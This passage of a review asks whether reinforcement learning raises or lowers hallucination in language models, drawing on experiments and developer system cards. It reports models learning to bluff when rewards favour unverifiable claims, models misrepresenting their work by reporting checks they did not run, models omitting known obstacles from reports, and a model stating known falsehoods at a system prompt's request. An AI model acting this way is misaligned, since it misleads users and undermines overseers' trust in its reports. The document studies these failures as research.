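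In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the full sequence. They compared twelve models in six groups on TruthfulQA, a similar Chinese test, and a test in which the model judges which of two answers is true. The reasoning models hallucinated much more than the others, and R1 hallucinated much more than V3. However, only two of the groups included a model that was itself trained with RL for reasoning, because the other reasoning models had learned from R1's traces through SFT.

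The two papers may both be right about R1. It could recall more facts than V3 while more often repeating misconceptions or abandoning a correct judgment while reasoning. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. A reward for the final answer doesn't penalize such steps if the answer is right. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) also treat the effect of the full sequence as an open debate.

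Li and Ng also offer a theory, which is partly convincing. They point out that a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question earns 0 every time, so a correctness reward does nothing to change that answer. They also argue that RL has to keep the model's outputs varied in order to find correct answers, which makes hallucination more likely. This is less convincing, because the research that Hu and colleagues survey shows that RL usually makes outputs much less varied.

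### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

A fairer way to compare RL with imitation is to train the same model both ways on the same questions. Gao and colleagues did this with Natural Questions, comparing ordinary SFT with RL on a binary reward. The table shows the share of wrong answers on Natural Questions and three other tests.

| Test | Llama: untrained | Llama: SFT | Llama: RL | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: SFT | Qwen: RL |
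|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.3% | 60.0% | 43.7% | 44.5% | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| TriviaQA | 27.1% | 29.8% | 23.2% | 33.3% | 39.7% | 35.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 43.9% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 35.0% | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 18.0% | 22.4% | 17.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 12.4% |

RL produced fewer wrong answers than SFT in all eight comparisons, and also in TruthRL's runs with a binary reward. Models trained with either method never abstained, so RL gave fewer wrong answers only because it gave more correct ones. It may do so partly because it favors the model's most likely answer, as in the example of the March or May birthday.

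Compared with the untrained models, RL lowered Llama's error rate on every test and raised Qwen's on every test. Before training, Llama declined no more than 6% of the questions on any test, so RL could not make it attempt many more. Qwen declined 32.5% of Natural Questions, and RL turned those abstentions into attempts, many of them wrong.

These results show that reinforcement learning neither always reduces hallucination nor always increases it. When the reward is for correctness alone, a model gives fewer false answers only if its correct answers increase by more than its abstentions decrease. Whether this happens varies with the starting model, even when the data and the reward are the same.

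### Adding a score for confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that subtracts a penalty for misjudged confidence from the reward for correctness. The penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). An answer given with 90% confidence has a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

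Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The ordinary reward averages 0.3 whatever confidence the model states. Under RLCR, overstating confidence lowers the average reward, from 0.09 if the model states 30% to −0.27 if it states 90%.

With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest one. In this example, the honest answer would average about −0.31, but the model could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem.

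The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and six other tasks, including closed-book questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Calibration error is reported in percentage points.

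| Model | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tasks: correct | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| RL, correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RL, correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Ordinary RL reduced calibration error on HotpotQA apparently by making the model right more often, without making it less confident. Its error of 37 points equals the share of questions it got wrong, and the same is true of its 46 points on new tasks. A model that stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer would produce these figures, whereas the base model's figures imply an average confidence of about 93%. On the new tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration worsened. The model's stated confidence after ordinary RL was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

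Adding the Brier score to the reward made it much easier for users, or a program that withholds doubtful answers, to tell which answers to distrust, but about 38% of answers on HotpotQA were still wrong. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary RL model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points on HotpotQA and from 46 to 39 on the other tasks.

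A separate model trained to predict whether the ordinary RL model's answers were right did nearly as well as RLCR, with errors of 7 and 24 points. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that an outside measure can match RL at choosing which answers to withhold. RLCR's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a second large model.

The results after training on math were similar. On other tasks, calibration error was 45 points for the base model, 49 after ordinary RL and 25 after RLCR. A short supervised stage before RLCR, which trained the model to imitate 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, lowered the error further to 18 points but also reduced accuracy on those tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

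### When a checker can confirm only one of the answers

Some tasks have no complete answer key. A test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing the tests doesn't prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) used this asymmetry to study when RL teaches a model to bluff. The models could either call a Python function buggy and supply an input to show that it fails, or call it correct without evidence. They received a reward of r if the input did make the function fail, and b whenever they called a function correct, even if it was buggy.

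Suppose a share p of the model's proposed inputs work, each working input earns a reward of r, and bluffing earns b. Looking for a bug then earns a higher average reward than bluffing when p·r is greater than b. One code model started with p = 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Across two code models, a set of logic puzzles and a set of math problems, no run with p·r above b ended with the model giving the response with the guaranteed reward almost everywhere. On the math problems, that response was "I don't know," so the same rule predicted when a model would stop answering.

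Making r much larger caused the opposite error. When p·r was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

Near the threshold, the outcome also depended on whether the model could improve. On the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a real checker with a lottery that gave rewards at the model's initial success rate, so the two had the same average value at the start. With p·r at 95% of b, all four runs with the checker fell toward bluffing and then recovered, because the model's honest attempts became more successful. All four runs with the lottery ended in bluffing. Even after a collapse into bluffing on the puzzles, a simple probe from before RL could still be used to recover the right verdict from the network's internal state, so the model still had the information needed to answer truthfully, though it had learned to give the answer that was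 rewarded.

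## Hallucination rates of released models

The controlled experiments used small models and short training runs. Released models have had far more training of every kind, including RL. Their developers publish hallucination figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Most of these figures have improved since 2025, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from RL, partly because the figures measure different things.

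### Three ways to count errors

Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 closed-book questions correctly. The first declines to answer most of the rest, while the second guesses. A third model knows much more than either but also guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
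| Cautious | 40 | 10 | 50 | 17% | +30 |
| Guesser | 40 | 55 | 5 | 92% | −15 |
| Better-informed guesser | 80 | 18 | 2 | 90% | +62 |

The first two models have similar accuracy, although one makes more than five times as many errors. The error rate captures this difference, but it depends on both how much a model knows and what it does when it doesn't know the answer. The better-informed of the models that guess makes few errors mainly because it knows most of the answers.

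The measure closest to Schulman's concern is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model failed to answer correctly, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. On the SimpleQA figures from Kalai and colleagues, this bluffing rate is 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. However, it is a poor guide to which model to trust. It barely distinguishes a better-informed model that guesses from an ordinary one that guesses, and a model that declined every question would get a perfect 0%.

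All of these measures treat an answer as either an attempt or a refusal. A model that writes "I think it's 1912, but I'm not sure" gets no credit for the warning if the date is wrong.

### From o1 to o3

The best-known case of a newer model doing worse dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* included results from PersonQA, a hallucination test that covers publicly available facts about people. Willison (2025) reproduced the results in *21st April 2025*, and the other columns can be calculated from them if both published rates are shares of all questions.

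| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% | +31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% | +26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% | −12 |

OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that the cause needed more research. Consistent with this, o3 gave 12 points more correct answers than o1 and 17 points more wrong ones. Judged by accuracy alone, o3 is clearly better, but a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would be slightly better off with o1.

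OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. Size explains the model's low accuracy better than its errors. A model with less knowledge should decline to answer more often, yet o4-mini declined less than half as often as o1. GPT-5-mini frequently abstained on SimpleQA, which shows that a small model can decline instead of guessing.

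OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 to reason with RL, so o3's higher hallucination rate, which people often cite as evidence that RL makes hallucination worse, doesn't come from a comparison with a model trained by imitation alone. More training on a correctness-only reward could have made o3 less likely to abstain, as in the experiments on the hallucination tax. A change in the instruction data, or a decision that o1 was declining to answer too often, could also explain the increase.

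Willison wasn't sure that the increase deserved the dozens of headlines it got, and noted that OpenAI didn't seem to have shared further details of PersonQA. Without seeing the questions, outsiders can't tell whether o3's extra errors were invented biographies or small mistakes about well-known people.

### GPT-5 and its successors

OpenAI's later figures, all from its own measurements, are mostly better, but they come from different tests. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) covers the launch of GPT-5, and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 11, 2025) describes GPT-5.2. AI Tools Verified (2026) gives a figure for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then the default model in ChatGPT. Van Weelie's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gives one for GPT-5.6 Sol, and *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) gives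 one for GPT-6 Sol.

| Date | Newer and older model | What OpenAI counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-4o | incorrect claims | 9.6%, down from 12.9% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-4o | responses with a major factual error | 44% fewer |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking | incorrect claims | 0.8%, down from 1.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking | responses with a major error | 5.8%, down from 8.8% |
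| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant | hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts | 52.5% fewer |
| August 2026 | updated GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 Instant | responses with a factual error | about 68% fewer |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol | mistakes in conversations that users had flagged | about half as many |

Multiplying these reductions together or comparing rates between rows would be wrong. GPT-5 had an error rate of 9.6% in the August 2025 test, while the reasoning version, GPT-5 Thinking, had a rate of 1.1% in the December test. The newer GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse in the December test, at 1.5%.

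A model's measured hallucination rate also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. A developer can lower the rate per claim by having the model add easy true statements, or lower the rate per response by having it write less, without making the model any better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

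### What the GPT-6 test measures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination test based on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the family, did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna also improved on their predecessors. The table of contents of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the October card for GPT-6.1 Terra, lists the same test.

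OpenAI's test uses real conversations, which represent what people ask better than trivia questions do, but it selects conversations in which earlier models failed. This favors any model that makes its errors in different conversations. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of conversations, but never in the same ones. On the conversations where the older model failed, its error rate is 100% and the newer model's is 0%, although they are equally accurate overall. The bias in OpenAI's test must be smaller than this, since related models share many errors and the flagged conversations came from several models. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates overstate errors in ordinary use, and the same selection could also exaggerate the improvement.

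Users, like RLHF labelers, can flag only the errors they notice. A model could improve greatly on this test by correcting the errors people notice, without becoming any more willing to admit ignorance where people would miss its errors.

Shorter answers could explain some of GPT-6 Sol's gain. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol's answers on HealthBench, a test of health advice, were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If answers to the flagged conversations shrank as much, a response that used to make ten claims would make five or six. With the same 5% chance of error per claim, the share of responses with an error would fall from 40% to about 25%, which would account for most of the halving that OpenAI reports. Length doesn't explain Astra's gain, because its HealthBench answers averaged 1,760 characters, compared with 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

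The gains were largest when the models did very little reasoning, which counts against the idea that GPT-6 makes fewer errors only because it reasons for longer. Neither measure separates correct answers from abstentions, so the gains could come from more knowledge, more selective answering or both.

### Claude models and the return of guessing

Anthropic's figures include more detail about abstention. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's results on ECLeKTic, which tests whether a model can recall facts in one language that it probably learned in another. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly, the lowest rate among the models compared, and responded "Unsure" to 55.2%.

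If the remaining 32.7% were correct, the model got 73% of its attempts right and gave a false answer to only 18% of the questions it didn't get right. For o3 on PersonQA, the second figure was 80%. The questions are too different for a direct comparison, but a leading model in 2026 could decline to answer more than half the questions on a hard test, which does not fit the claim that current training always produces models that bluff.

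The same summary gives results for questions with false premises, one of the cases where Schulman wanted models to challenge the user. Mythos Preview responded honestly to 80.0% of them, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that hallucination had "markedly improved" between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

Then the trend partly reversed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, wrong answers increased slightly more than correct ones. The same change occurred from o1 to o3, apparently on a larger scale. The result also applies to a model the public can use, because Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are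 the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Mythos 5.1 gives more correct answers and more wrong ones because it answers at a lower level of confidence. A developer could therefore count it as progress or as a setback, depending on whether it looked only at accuracy or only at errors. Developers can raise or lower this confidence threshold, so a fall in hallucination from one release to the next may not continue.

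### What developers say they changed

OpenAI has described a use of RL that closely resembles Schulman's proposal. According to the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including some with disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Earlier reasoning models had tended to invent information when a browsing tool failed.

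OpenAI tested the same kind of situation in GPT-6 Astra. The model received a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool was unavailable, and OpenAI counted how often the final message failed to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, it failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it hadn't done. (A ratio can hide how common a failure is, since a drop from 50% to 5% and one from 1% to 0.1% are both tenfold.)

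These are real gains in honesty, and rewards may well have produced them. But a broken search tool is an easier case than an unfamiliar film. The developer broke the tool and so knows the right response, and the error message appears in the model's input. The right response to a question about an unfamiliar film depends on what the particular model has learned.

OpenAI describes the training of the GPT-6 models in more general terms. It says it improved alignment at every stage, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during RL, and taught the model its rules of behavior through many varied examples. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* adds that OpenAI trained these two cheaper models with similar methods and that Astra's advances in factuality carried over to them. These descriptions don't identify which change reduced the errors.

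Some newer models are also less honest than earlier ones in certain situations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the November 2026 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and the harm seemed low. In both cases the model had the relevant information but left it out or contradicted it, so better knowledge of its own limits would not have helped.

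### Why the trend can't isolate RL

A developer may change a model's size, pretraining data, demonstrations, rewards, search tools and reasoning length between releases. OpenAI reports that at least the pretraining data and the RL grading both changed for GPT-6. None of the published comparisons compares one of these models with a copy trained without RL.

A newer model can make fewer errors than an older one even if it bluffs more. Suppose the older model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and gives a false answer to 60% of the others, which makes 30 errors. The newer model knows 70 answers but gives a false answer to 80% of the others, which makes 24. The hallucination rate has fallen by a fifth, even though the newer model is a third more likely to bluff when it doesn't know the answer. The knowledge gained from larger models and better data can therefore hide a harmful effect of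 RL. Harder test questions can likewise hide the benefit of making a model more cautious.

Search adds a similar complication. A model that looks up the film's title no longer has to assess whether it can recall it, so its error rate reflects how well it searches and reads. Search is probably better for users, but error rates measured with it provide little evidence about the closed-book behavior that the original argument was about.

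Open models with published checkpoints avoid some of these problems because researchers can test the same network before and after each training stage. In the clearest case, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 and found that it abstained less often after the final RL stage. Their comparison holds size, architecture and pretraining data fixed, which no comparison between GPT or Claude releases does. It therefore isolates the effect of an RL stage better than comparing o1 with o3 does, and in both cases the later model did worse.

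The comparison of Tülu 3 checkpoints still has two gaps. It tested unanswerable questions, not unfamiliar facts, and each training stage used different prompts as well as a different algorithm. The last stage rewarded correct answers to questions that had answers, so the checkpoints don't show what RL would have done with a reward for declining to answer. Becker and colleagues' test of OLMo 3 did measure factual claims, but the models it compared had learned from different instruction data.
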